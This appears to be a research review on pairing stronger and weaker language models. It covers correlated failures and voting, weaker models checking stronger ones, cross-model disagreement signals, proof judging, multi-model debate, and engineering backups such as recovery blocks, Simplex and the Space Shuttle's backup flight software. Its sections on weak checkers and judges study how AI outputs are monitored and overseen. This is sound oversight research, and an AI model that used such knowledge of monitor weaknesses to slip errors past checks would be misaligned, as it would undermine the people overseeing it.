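Similarity also affects how models judge one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. As a judge, Qwen 2.5 72B accepted 71% of the answers from the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% compared with 41%). All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for the accuracy of the model being judged.

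The leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues suggests a reason. A judge that marks answers by comparing them with its own accepts any mistake it would have made and rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong. In their test, judges therefore overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

### Evidence from programs written by twelve models

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found that the stronger a model was, the less its failures resembled those of other models.

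Nogueira and colleagues asked twelve models to solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt and five attempts at each combination, which produced about 200,000 programs. Each program first had to pass an acceptance test of three basic checks, and 40.8% failed it. The researchers then compared which of the other tests each pair of programs failed.

The score for a pair of models is the number of tests that both models' programs fail, minus the number expected by chance, divided by the standard deviation of that number. A pair whose failures are independent scores about zero. The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. On ordinary tests, the least similar pair was GPT-OSS, the strongest of the twelve models, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, with a score of 0.80. The pair of Claude 3 Haiku and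 DeepSeek-Coder-v2, two weak models, scored 2.40.

Nogueira and colleagues found that voting improved on the average program's reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. The improvement was 43% of that amount for groups of three and 44% for groups of five, but only 27% and 24% for groups drawn from a single model. The average program had a reliability of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for a vote of three and 0.91 for a vote of five. Mixing programming languages helped less than mixing models, and varying the prompt made little difference.

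Adding versions made some pairs of weak models less reliable. When Ministral 3 14B and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B wrote all five programs in a group, the vote was less reliable than the average program. The most reliable pair, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues advise testing the best single model before paying for several.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the grid's contents were arranged. Programs with different patterns of failure can therefore share the same mistake. On another problem, four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs that ran out of time, and the strongest models wrote none. The strong models may look distinctive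 mainly because they avoid simple mistakes that the weaker ones share.

### How far the choice of measure explains the conflict

Ali adjusted the correlation between models because a wide capability gap makes a pair look more diverse than it is. Other similarity measures can have the same bias, as these three pairs on yes-or-no questions show.

| Failures of the two models | Both fail | Leading model's failures the partner can rescue | Correlation of failures | Similarity by Goel and colleagues' measure |
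|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same 2% of inputs | 2% | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2% and 10%, nested | 2% | None | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| 2% and 10%, independent | 0.2% | 90% | 0 | 0 |

The partners in the first two rows are equally unable to rescue anything, but the second looks far more diverse.

The score used by Nogueira and colleagues has the same bias. It is the ordinary correlation between two programs' failures, multiplied by √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Their least similar pair of models was also very unequal in strength, as 80.0% of GPT-OSS's programs passed every test and only 44.6% of Gemini's did. The strongest model's average similarity compares it only with weaker models. The low scores therefore don't show that two strong models would fail differently from each other.

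The multiplier also makes edge cases look more strongly correlated than they are. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge-case tests on average. The larger number of tests alone would account for most of the rise from 2.04 to 3.39.

GPT-OSS and Gemini also achieved the largest share of the possible gain from voting, at 0.59 for groups of three and 0.69 for groups of five. But this gain is measured against the average member, so a group improves on its average when two GPT-OSS programs outvote a faulty one from Gemini, even though the Gemini program did not correct any errors.

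The measures on both sides of the conflict also leave out the problems that one model solves and the other doesn't, which are much of what an operator needs to know about. Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study covers only questions that both models got wrong. Nogueira and colleagues can calculate their score only when both programs fail at least one test on the same problem.

The kind of task matters too. On a multiple-choice question, two strong models may choose the same wrong option because it is tempting or because the answer key is wrong. Both causes are probably more common among the few questions that strong models still miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tries to correct for tempting options by using other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong answers to each question would match anyway. Nogueira and colleagues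 don't have this problem, because they count two programs as failing together even if their wrong outputs differ.

The studies also tested very different groups of models. The leaderboard studies covered hundreds, while Nogueira and colleagues tested twelve. Six of those twelve had 16 billion parameters or fewer, and none was a developer's most capable model. The strong models in the twelve would be trailing models in late 2026.

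Most of the conflict could therefore come from how the models were compared. Both sets of results would make sense if strong models share many mistakes but still look different from weak ones. Some real difference between code and multiple-choice questions can't be ruled out, because neither side applied its measure to the other's data.

Another experiment by Goel and colleagues comes closer to measuring how often a weak model is right when a stronger one is wrong. They paired small models of one to three billion parameters with larger ones of seven to nine billion on 15 language tasks. After training on correct answers, the larger models averaged 86.3%. Adding the questions that only the small model got right would have raised this to 89.2%, so the small models were right on about a fifth of the larger models' failures. If failures had been independent, they would have been right on about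 four fifths, in line with their average accuracy of 79.2%. The small models thus mostly failed on the questions the larger ones failed on, and got only about a quarter as many of them right as they would have under independence. This ratio is within the range Ali found for larger models.

### When every model fails

Pairwise measures don't show how often every model in a group fails on the same question. Chen (2026) measured this rate, β, in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*. No method that chooses among the models' answers can be right more than 1 − β of the time. This limit applies to simple and weighted votes, and even to a judge that always picks a correct answer when there is one. It doesn't apply if another model reads the answers and writes a new one.

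Chen tested 67 models from 21 developers on 330 questions from MATH-500, a set of open-answer competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the questions, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the average correlation between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on 2.1%, and one that used each pair's own correlation predicted 2.3%. Because the observed rate is based on only 17 questions, its 95% interval is wide, from 3.0% to 8.1%.

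The prediction from average correlation was accurate for two models but became steadily worse as Chen added more. Pairwise figures can't determine how often three or more models fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all questions, and every pair fails together on a quarter. These figures would fit if all three models failed together on one quarter of the questions and a different model failed alone on each of the other quarters. They would also fit if no model failed on the first quarter and a different pair failed on each of the others, in which case all three would never fail together.

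Chen's explanation is that some questions are hard for every model. In Eckhardt and Lee's account, this is the extreme case where θ equals 1 for a small share of inputs. Adding models can't help with those questions, but it makes the models less likely to all fail by chance on the others.

The best model was right on 83.6% of the MATH-500 questions, and at least one model was right on 94.8%, so a perfect choice of model for each question would have raised accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Choosing the right model is difficult, however. On an easier mix of questions, Chen trained a program to choose among 15 models, and it achieved only about 9% of the possible gain, an amount that could be due to chance. Three methods that were more sophisticated achieved none of the gain.

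Multiple-choice tests can hide these shared failures. In a set of 130 multiple-choice science questions, Chen found none that all 52 models missed. When Chen removed the options from 79 of them, there were ten that every model missed. The options had probably let some models guess correctly, which may also have happened on the Colombian law questions.

### Choosing between a near-peer and a weaker partner

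In most of the available results, combining models works better when the partners are close to the leading model in accuracy. Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, a group's vote was about 10 percentage points less accurate than its best member on hard questions and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

The results were better when Chen used six models with similar accuracies, from 74% to 86.5%. Groups of three different models beat three answers from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, and the gain ranged from 1 to 5 points across 60 different divisions of the data. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.80 for repeated answers from the best model. On MATH-500, where different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, the gain was 2 points and could have been due to chance. Chen therefore considers the benefit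 of diversity at matched quality supported in one setting but not established in general.

Kim and colleagues' leaderboard study also found an advantage for more accurate models in a simulation of hiring. Simulated employers used language models to rank applicants, and human ratings showed which applicants were best. Employers hired more of the best applicants when they used recent models from different companies than when they used a random mix of models, even though the recent models made more similar mistakes. Employers did worst when they all used the same model.

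The calculation in the table shows why a vote needs models of similar accuracy. It assumes that the leading model fails on 2% of inputs. A "quarter of independence" means that, where the leading model fails, the partner is right on a quarter as many inputs as it would be if their failures were independent, roughly as in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

| Partner | Inputs it could rescue, per 100 | Inputs it could damage, per 100 |
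|---|---|---|
| Fails on 10%, independent | 1.80 | 9.80 |
| Fails on 10%, a quarter of independence | 0.45 | 8.45 |
| Fails on 3%, a quarter of independence | 0.49 | 1.49 |

The near-peer model in the last row could overturn about three correct answers for every wrong one it could correct. For the weaker model, the ratio is more than five to one even with full independence, and about 19 to one at the more realistic level. At that level, a vote that accepted all of the weaker model's corrections would have to reject about 95% of its mistakes to break even.

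The ranking changes if the operator can reliably tell which of two conflicting answers is right. Damage then matters little, and an independent weak model could rescue nearly four times as many inputs as the near-peer. But this advantage would appear only if weaker models were far more independent than those in Goel and colleagues' experiment.

*CritICL* (2026) found that weak and strong models from the same family made similar kinds of mistakes, while models from different families were much less alike. Pairing a leading model with a smaller one from its own family is therefore likely to be a poor choice, though the advantage of using a different family may be modest. In Chen's tests with 15 models, the average correlation between errors was 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families on the easier questions, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder ones.

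These studies don't settle whether the best partner for a particular leading model in late 2026 is a near-peer or a weaker model. An operator can find out by giving each candidate the inputs the leading model got wrong, counting how many it gets right, and then checking how often it fails on the other inputs. But if the leading model fails on 2% of inputs, 1,000 inputs with known answers would provide only about 20 failures for comparing the candidates.

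## Using a weaker model to check a stronger one's honest mistakes

Checking, unlike voting, only requires noticing a fault, which can be much easier than producing the answer. A model may therefore be able to check work it couldn't have done itself. This section covers unintended mistakes, not faults that a model hides from its checker.

On some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than producing it. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, study how a reviewer with limited time can decide whether to accept a claim from a far more capable model. One of their examples is Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication. Suppose a model returns C as the product of two large matrices, A and B. The checker picks a random column of zeros and ones, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. The two always match if C is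 right, and they differ at least half the time if it is wrong. Five such tests miss a wrong product at most once in 32 times, and they never reject a correct one if the checker's arithmetic is right.

Another of their examples, a conference schedule, is less favourable. If the schedule must meet 100 requirements and breaks one, checking a single requirement at random finds the fault only 1% of the time.

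Most work has no such test. A language model that checks an argument has to read and judge it, so it will miss some faults and raise some false alarms. How much a false alarm matters depends on what the system does next.

### What happens after a flag

| Response to a flag | Cost of a false alarm | Can the weaker model overrule the leading one? |
|---|---|---|
| The checker's answer replaces the leading model's | A right answer may become a wrong one | Yes |
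| The system blocks the output | Nobody gets a right answer | Yes, but it can't substitute its own answer |
| The leading model tries again | Extra computation, and perhaps a spoiled answer | Only if the leading model has to satisfy the checker |
| A person decides | The person's time | No |

Letting the weaker model replace the stronger model's answer gives it the most authority, more than it has in a majority vote, where another model has to vote the same way. Letting it block the stronger model's answer gives it a veto.

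If a retry lets the stronger model read the weaker checker's objection and keep its answer, the stronger model makes the final decision. But if the operator sends the output back until the checker accepts it, the checker has a veto, and the final output is whatever convinces it.

When flags go to a person, that person makes the decision, at least formally, but someone who can't follow the leading model's work may simply side with one of the two models.

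The checker can also affect the outcome when it raises no flag. If the operator skips a review because the checker approved the output, any fault the checker missed goes through unexamined.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a checker catches half of the leading model's errors and flags 5% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens over 10,000 outputs with two leading models of different quality.

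| | Leading model errs 2% of the time | Leading model errs 0.2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 100 of 200 | 10 of 20 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 490 of 9,800 | 499 of 9,980 |
| Real alarms | About one in six | About one in fifty |

In general, if the leading model's error rate is e, the checker's catch rate is c and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of alarms that are real is

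ec / (ec + (1 − e)f).

When errors are rare, even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones, because nearly all the outputs being checked are correct.

Replacing flagged answers with the checker's own works badly with either leading model. If each question has one right answer and the checker flags every answer that differs from its own, every false alarm replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Even if the checker corrected all 100 errors it caught, the system would make 590 errors instead of 200. With the better leading model, it would make 509 instead of 20.

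Blocking roughly halves the error rate among the outputs that get through, from 2% to 1.1% with the weaker leading model and from 0.2% to 0.1% with the better one. For every error stopped, it also blocks about five correct outputs in the first case and about fifty in the second. That could be worthwhile for large bank transfers but not for routine questions.

The value of a retry depends on how the leading model reacts to a mistaken objection. If it fixes half of the real errors when asked to look again, a retry helps overall only if the model spoils fewer than about one in ten of the correct answers it reconsiders. With the better leading model, the limit is one in a hundred.

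If a person spends ten minutes reviewing each flag, finding one error takes about an hour with the weaker leading model and eight and a half hours with the better one. Reviewers who find a real error only once in fifty flags may also stop looking carefully.

Reducing false alarms would help more than catching more errors. Even if the checker caught every error the better leading model made, only about one alarm in 26 would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5% would bring that back to one in six, even if the checker caught no more errors than it does now.

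### Why better models' mistakes are harder to catch

In practice, the checker tends to catch a smaller share of errors as the leading model improves, whereas the calculation holds that share at half. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning problems. In nearly half of the pairings, the checker was worse at the problems than the model it checked. Each checker saw a problem and a solution, reasoned in writing and then gave a verdict.

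Qwen 2.5 72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3 32B. The comparison covers only problems on which every model produced at least one wrong solution, so harder problems don't explain the drop. Weaker models often contradicted themselves or made other errors visible on the surface, while a stronger model tended to make one early mistake and then reason consistently from it.

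If the catch rate in the example fell in the same proportion, from 50% to 12.5%, only about one alarm in 200 would be real with the better leading model. The false-alarm rate may also fall, since the checkers accepted slightly more of the correct solutions from stronger models. But operators use stronger models for harder problems, and the checkers rejected more correct solutions to those.

Zhou and colleagues found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, which likely explains those extra false alarms. On hard problems, 39.1% of the false alarms the team examined involved a mistake in the checker's own solution. A checker that works this way loses the advantage of not having to produce the answer, so it can't reliably check problems it can't solve.

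Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o with Qwen 2.5 7B as filters that discard answers they judge wrong. The difference between the filters shrank as the model being checked got stronger, because neither raised a strong model's accuracy by more than about ten percentage points. Checking helped weaker models most. On moderately difficult mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o cut the gap between Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 2 27B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

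### Disagreement as a warning sign

A checker doesn't have to give a verdict at all. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured how surprising one model's answer was to another. The second model reads the question and the answer once, without writing anything. At each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to what the first model actually wrote. Gorbett and Jana combine these into a score called cross-model perplexity:

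exp(−(1/T) × the sum of ln p over the answer's T tokens),

where p is the probability of each token. The score is 1 if the second model was certain of every token, and rises as the answer becomes more surprising. They also tested cross-model entropy, which measures how uncertain the second model was at each position, whatever the first model wrote there.

They measure success by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning score gives 1.

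The seven models came from five families and had between 270 million and 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, the average AUROC over 15 pairs was 0.73 for cross-model perplexity and 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. The second model helps most when the first is confidently wrong, because the first model's own uncertainty is then too low to flag the error.

An AUROC of 0.73 is still modest for flagging wrong answers. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flags 5% of the right answers catches about a fifth of the wrong ones. If the leading model errs 2% of the time, about one in twelve flagged answers would actually be wrong. The checker in the earlier example, which catches half of the wrong answers, would need an AUROC of about 0.88.

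On MMLU, the quality of the signal had almost no relation to the capability gap (rank correlation 0.12), and some of the best results came from pairs of models of the same size but different families. On TriviaQA, a test of open-answer factual questions, a stronger second model helped (correlation 0.63). Pairs with a large gap had an average AUROC of 0.78, compared with 0.59 for pairs with a small one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that models of similar ability often lack the same facts, so neither gives the other's mistakes a low probability.

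They conclude that, on tasks like MMLU, a checker need not be stronger than the model it checks. That may be right, but their results don't show that a checker can be weaker. The second model was at least as accurate as the first in all 59 comparisons across the four tests, a limit they acknowledge.

In the five comparisons where the two models' accuracies were within five percentage points of each other, the first model's own uncertainty predicted its errors better than cross-model perplexity did. On TriviaQA, Qwen 2.5 7B was one point more accurate than Mistral 7B, but its perplexity on Mistral's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. The correlation of 0.12 leaves out the two close pairs on MMLU. Including them raises it to about 0.32, though 15 pairs are too few to establish a trend of that size.

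Two of the alternatives they tested help explain what the checker contributes. Asking the second model whether the answer was correct gave an AUROC of 0.52 on MMLU, barely better than guessing. Having it answer the question itself and comparing the two answers gave 0.76 on MMLU and 0.90 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which cross-model perplexity scored only 0.62. In mathematics, then, most of the benefit came from a second model that could solve the problem, which is what a weaker checker is least able to do.

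### Judging proofs

Mathematical proofs offer a better test of whether a model can check work beyond its own ability, because experts can mark both a model's proofs and its verdicts. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by leading models, had experts mark them, and asked eleven models to judge them. The same models also wrote proofs of their own. The last column of the table applies each model's results to a prover that errs 2% of the time.

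| Model | Undergraduate problems it proves | Invalid proofs it rejects | Valid proofs it accepts | Real alarms at a 2% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 64.5% | 73.3% | 78.9% | One in 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 37.9% | 96.4% | One in 6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 70.6% | 78.1% | One in 16 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 38.7% | 95.2% | One in 7 |

The weakest prover, gpt-oss-120b, judges proofs almost exactly as well as Claude Opus 4.8, although Opus proves almost three times as many problems. The results for gpt-oss-120b are also close to those of the hypothetical checker in the false-alarm calculation. GPT-5.5 catches far more invalid proofs but raises so many false alarms that a smaller share of its flags would be correct. Nearly all of its false alarms came from excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission as an error.

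All the models would probably do better in ordinary use than these rates suggest, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model's repeated verdicts disagreed and dropped the ones that were easy to judge.

On a set of 31 doctoral-level problems, models that were better at proving tended to reject more of the invalid proofs (rank correlation 0.78) but accept fewer of the valid ones (−0.49). The rank correlation between a model's success at proving and its overall score as a judge was only 0.21.

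A checker can also be right to reject a proof but give the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues also required the explanation to match the experts', GPT-5.5's success rate at rejecting invalid proofs fell from 73.3% to 55.1%, and gpt-oss-120b's fell from 38.7% to 32.0%. A person who receives such a rejection may still find the fault, but a leading model that tries again gets no useful guidance from it and may change a sound part of the proof.

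A model that is weak at writing proofs can be trained to judge them well. Kong and colleagues took Intern-S2-Preview-35B, which proves 27% of the undergraduate problems, and trained it on about 2,000 expert annotations and 1,200 repaired proofs. They then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs accepted it. On 94 proofs not used in training, this method rejected 85.0% of the invalid proofs and accepted 79.4% of the valid ones, compared with 80.0% and 63.2% for GPT-5.5. This is the clearest case here of a less capable model checking better than a more capable one, but the training depended on experts who could already judge the proofs.

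### Tasks on which checking was easier than producing

*Hard2Verify* (2025) gives some direct evidence that checking mathematics is easier than doing it. It had three models judge each step of their own solutions to very difficult problems, and all three judged steps correctly more often than they produced correct steps. A judge that accepted every step would be right only as often as the steps were, so the margin shows some ability to find faults. The paper suggests that checkers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check, but in this comparison each model judged only its own solutions.

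Checking is much easier for a model that already has the answer. Kong and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b to compare other models' verdicts with the experts' notes, and it agreed with human assessors 96.7% of the time, even though it missed most of the invalid proofs when it judged them without the notes. *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that a judge with a reference solution doesn't need to be as capable as a leading model. Weak judges are therefore useful for marking tests, but an operator who gives a leading model new problems has no reference solutions.

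The evidence is mixed on whether language models are better at checking facts than at producing them. People recognise a fact more easily than they recall it, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) found a similar advantage for checking in models trained on invented facts, but only at certain levels of exposure to those facts. It also cites an earlier study that found no such advantage for one model on a set of factual questions, and another that found models better at producing than at checking on a different kind of task.

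Code can be run, so checking it doesn't have to depend on a weaker model's opinion. The weaker model can write or choose the tests, and a failed test is strong evidence of a mistake if the expected result is right. Passing is much weaker evidence that the code is correct, since faulty programs passed Ron and colleagues' acceptance test.

Long agentic work, in which a model takes many actions over hours, is even harder to check. Zhou and colleagues' problems and Kong and colleagues' proofs include neither code nor agentic work, so applying their catch rates to such long tasks is a guess. False alarms also build up over a long task. A checker that wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, independently, would flag at least one step in 92% of flawless 50-step runs. Zhang and colleagues point out in their interactive-proof paper that, in any review made of small checks, each extra check makes a false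 claim less likely to pass but also gives a true one another chance to fail.

### When a stronger model listens to weaker ones

A retry becomes a discussion when the leading model reads the weaker model's reasons and both can change their answers. Several studies since 2025 have found that stronger models often give up correct answers in these discussions. Ideally, the models would choose the better-argued answer, so the group would benefit from what any member knows without letting the majority decide.

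Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer a question, read one another's reasoning over two rounds and then vote. The models were GPT-4o mini (the strongest), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions and in seven of the ten on MMLU, but raised it in six on GSM8K.

On MMLU, discussion raised the accuracy of the group with one model of each kind from 57.8% to 63.4%, but GPT-4o mini alone scored 82.6%. When two copies of GPT-4o mini discussed the questions with one weaker model, the group's accuracy fell by 1.6 or 2.0 points, depending on the weaker model. These falls are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, so the consistent decline on common-sense questions is better evidence of harm.

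Overall, models changed their answers from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This is partly to be expected of a good model, which has more right answers to lose. More tellingly, a model was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model agreed with it, as happens when a leading model finds an answer the others missed. Wynn and colleagues tried instructing the models to maximise a payoff for correct answers, but this did not reduce the harmful changes.

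Weaker partners caused a similar loss when models judged other models' answers. In *SLMJury*, the small model Qwen3 4B judged 87.81% of cases correctly on its own. Accuracy was 87.04% after discussion among three copies of it and 84.52% after discussion with two weaker models.

Stronger models are better at resisting a mistaken majority. In the logic puzzles tested in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer 34.4% of the time when the majority was wrong and GPT-5 mini 30.0%, but the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so only 3.6% of the time. When the majority started out right, all the models nearly always stayed with it. Good explanations from a strong model didn't always lead its teammates to correct themselves. On the larger puzzles, teammates did so 80% of the time when the reasoning came from GPT-5 mini, compared with 93% when it came from the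 weaker GPT-4.1 mini. The paper suggests that weaker models can't always tell how good an argument is.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a weak judge decide between the answers of two stronger models. They chose 620 difficult questions on which the models disagreed and one of them was right. The models either debated, each defending its first answer, or worked together to find the source of their disagreement and were free to change their answers. The judge was right 19.6% of the time without help, 49.2% after the debate and 62.1% after the cooperative discussion.

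That is a large improvement for the judge, but always following the better of the two models, which was right on 64.6% of these questions, would have worked slightly better than the whole procedure. The judge, GPT-4o mini, also contributed very little. When the two models reached agreement, it accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases.

The published counts of how often each model changed its answer show why the procedure worked better for some pairs than for others.

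| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

Claude Sonnet 4, paired with the weaker GPT-4o, gave up right answers almost as readily as wrong ones, and the judge's accuracy after their discussion was 56.5%, well below Claude's own 64.4%. Kimi K2 Thinking, paired with the weaker GLM-4.6, gave up wrong answers much more readily than right ones, and the judge reached 67.6%, above Kimi's own 64.9%. Jiang and colleagues likewise conclude that discussion helps when the models are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right.

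Knowing which model to believe can also help. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss questions for four rounds and then vote. They report that the teams fell up to 41.1% short of an ideal chooser that picks a right answer whenever any member has one. Compared with the best single model, the teams were between 0.5 and 2 percentage points worse on four tests and 10.5 points worse on the fifth, a set of competition mathematics problems. With 100 questions per test, only the last difference is large enough to mean much.

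The teams beat the best single model on four of the five tests when Pappu and colleagues told them which member was the most expert on each question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test of expert knowledge, the teams' accuracy rose from 28% to 36%, compared with 29% for the best model alone. But the researchers identified the expert using the answer key, which no operator would have for new questions.

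Naming the expert didn't help on every task. In one exercise, teams of models ranked items by their usefulness after a crash landing on the Moon, and only one member had NASA's reasoning. The teams' errors were about 80% larger than the expert's, whether or not the others knew which member was the expert. The other models tended to propose a compromise between their rankings and the expert's, and the expert often accepted it. Teams did better when the others deferred to the expert.

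An operator can get some of the benefit of discussion, without the risk of losing a correct answer, by saving the stronger model's answer before showing it the weaker models' objections. On questions with known answers, the operator can then compare the model's first and final answers to see whether the objections improve its work or just lead it to abandon correct answers.

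## Engineering designs that give unequal channels different jobs

A weaker model that votes on answers, or looks for mistakes in them, attempts much the same work as the stronger model. Safety engineers have often instead given the less capable component a smaller job and made it simple enough to trust with that job. Bishop notes that engineers of critical systems tend to combine parts that work in different ways. A nuclear plant, for example, may have shutdown rods, boron in its cooling water and a concrete containment building. Engineers call each part that can do the protective job a *channel*.

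### Recovery blocks

The recovery block, mentioned earlier as a precedent for checkers, puts two or more programs in order of preference. The first is the primary, usually the most capable, and the others are alternates. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, aimed at faults that remain in a design, and not only at hardware that breaks down. Teaching notes from the University of Pisa set out the procedure:

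1. The system saves a copy of its current state.
2. The primary runs and produces a result.
3. A check examines the result. If it passes, the system uses it and carries on.
4. If the result fails, the system restores the saved state, which undoes anything the primary changed. An alternate then runs, and its result faces the same check.
5. If every alternate fails, the system reports an error.

The literature calls this check an acceptance test, but unlike the acceptance test in N-version programming, it runs on every result.

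Sorting a list shows how unequal the programs can be. The primary could be a fast, intricate program, and the alternate a slow one that is short enough to prove correct. The check confirms that the output is in order and contains the same items as the input. If the check works and the system stops a primary that takes too long, the final list is always right, and an unreliable primary only makes sorting slower.

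Few tasks have such a complete check. In *Fault-Tolerant Sequential Programming Using Recovery Blocks*, Shrivastava and Akinpelu point out that when alternates offer a reduced service, a single check has to be lenient enough to pass the weakest alternate, so it also passes poor results from the primary. They solve this by adding a stricter check that applies only to the primary.

### The Simplex architecture

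A machine in motion can't use a recovery block in this form, because no program can put an aircraft back where it was a second ago. Lui Sha's Simplex architecture therefore switches programs before a failure happens. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) gives an early account of it. Slides based on Sha's *Simplicity to Control Complexity* show three parts: a complex controller that performs well, a simple one that performs less well but is highly reliable, and a safety check that decides which controller to use.

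The complex controller normally runs the machine. Engineers work out in advance the range of conditions from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. If the machine is about to leave that range, the simple controller takes over. Suppose the simple controller can right a self-balancing vehicle from any lean of up to 20 degrees. The switch then has to start early enough to finish before the lean reaches 20 degrees. The complex controller affects how smooth the ride is, but even a bad one can't tip the vehicle over as long as the simple controller, the check and the switch all work. Crenshaw (2008), in a dissertation that Sha supervised, describes this as keeping the safety of one algorithm while gaining the features of another.

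Hatton's choice between several ordinary versions and one good one leaves out the option of pairing a capable program with a small, dependable one. According to *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo's summary of Sha's 2001 paper of the same name, dividing a budget among diverse versions can raise or lower reliability, depending on the architecture. A simple, reliable core that keeps the critical functions working matters more than the degree of diversity.

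### The Space Shuttle's backup flight software

During launch and landing, four of the Space Shuttle's five main computers ran identical flight software. This protected the crew if a computer failed, but a software fault could disable all four at once. Chevers recounts in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that a review panel judged it an unnecessary risk to begin test flights without a backup. The panel worried about the complex way the computers stayed synchronized and the lack of direct manual control.

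A companion paper by Terry Humphrey and Charles Price explains why NASA chose a backup with reduced capability. NASA's designers felt they had already taken every practical measure inside the primary software. They could have had an isolated team write a second full version, much as in N-version programming, but NASA considered this too expensive and saw no need to duplicate functions that a backup could do without.

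The Shuttle's backup software ran on the fifth computer. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), it contained only what the Shuttle needed to complete ascent or entry safely, stay under control in orbit, and manage onboard systems during ascent and entry. It used almost 100,000 words of memory, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary software.

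The Shuttle's backup system tracked the flight throughout ascent and descent, but its outputs were not compared with the primary system's in a vote, and only the crew could put it in control. A training manual, *Data Processing System Principles and Interfaces*, lists the conditions under which flight rules required the crew to do so during ascent, including the loss of the group of primary computers, equipment failures that left the primary system unable to control the vehicle, and a failure to begin a roll on schedule.

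NASA also required that the backup not make the primary less reliable in any way. The primary therefore received no data from the backup. The backup took a small amount of essential data from the primary, compared the copies from the different computers, and checked that the values were reasonable.

NASA trusted the backup because of its limited size and extensive testing. The first version, for the landing tests, had about 12,000 words, and a team of fewer than 50 people ran hundreds of simulated flights with it. The orbital version was about eight times larger and much harder to test. Because the backup would take over only after a massive failure, engineers added 37 tests that started from very abnormal conditions. Chevers reports that all but a few succeeded and attributes the failures to mistakes in running the tests.

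The backup's developers reused test data from the primary to save money. In one case the two systems' results agreed closely but were both wrong. The team then did more of its own analysis.

No crew had engaged the backup when Chevers wrote, so confidence in it came from testing. NASA had planned to remove it after the first orbital flights, but retained it because changes to the primary software kept introducing new errors. NASA's Orion capsule uses the same arrangement. *Orion Backup Flight Software (BFS)* describes a backup that has different hardware, a different operating system and a different compiler, and that takes over only if the primary fails.

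### The secondary protection system at Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in England, has two systems that can shut down the reactor. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, describe the primary as a computer system with about 100,000 lines of code. It needs that much code partly because it tests itself and manages its own spare hardware. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software was free of faults, so the requirement was that it fail on no more than one in 1,000 *demands*, meaning occasions when the reactor needs to shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does not depend on software, and is much simpler.

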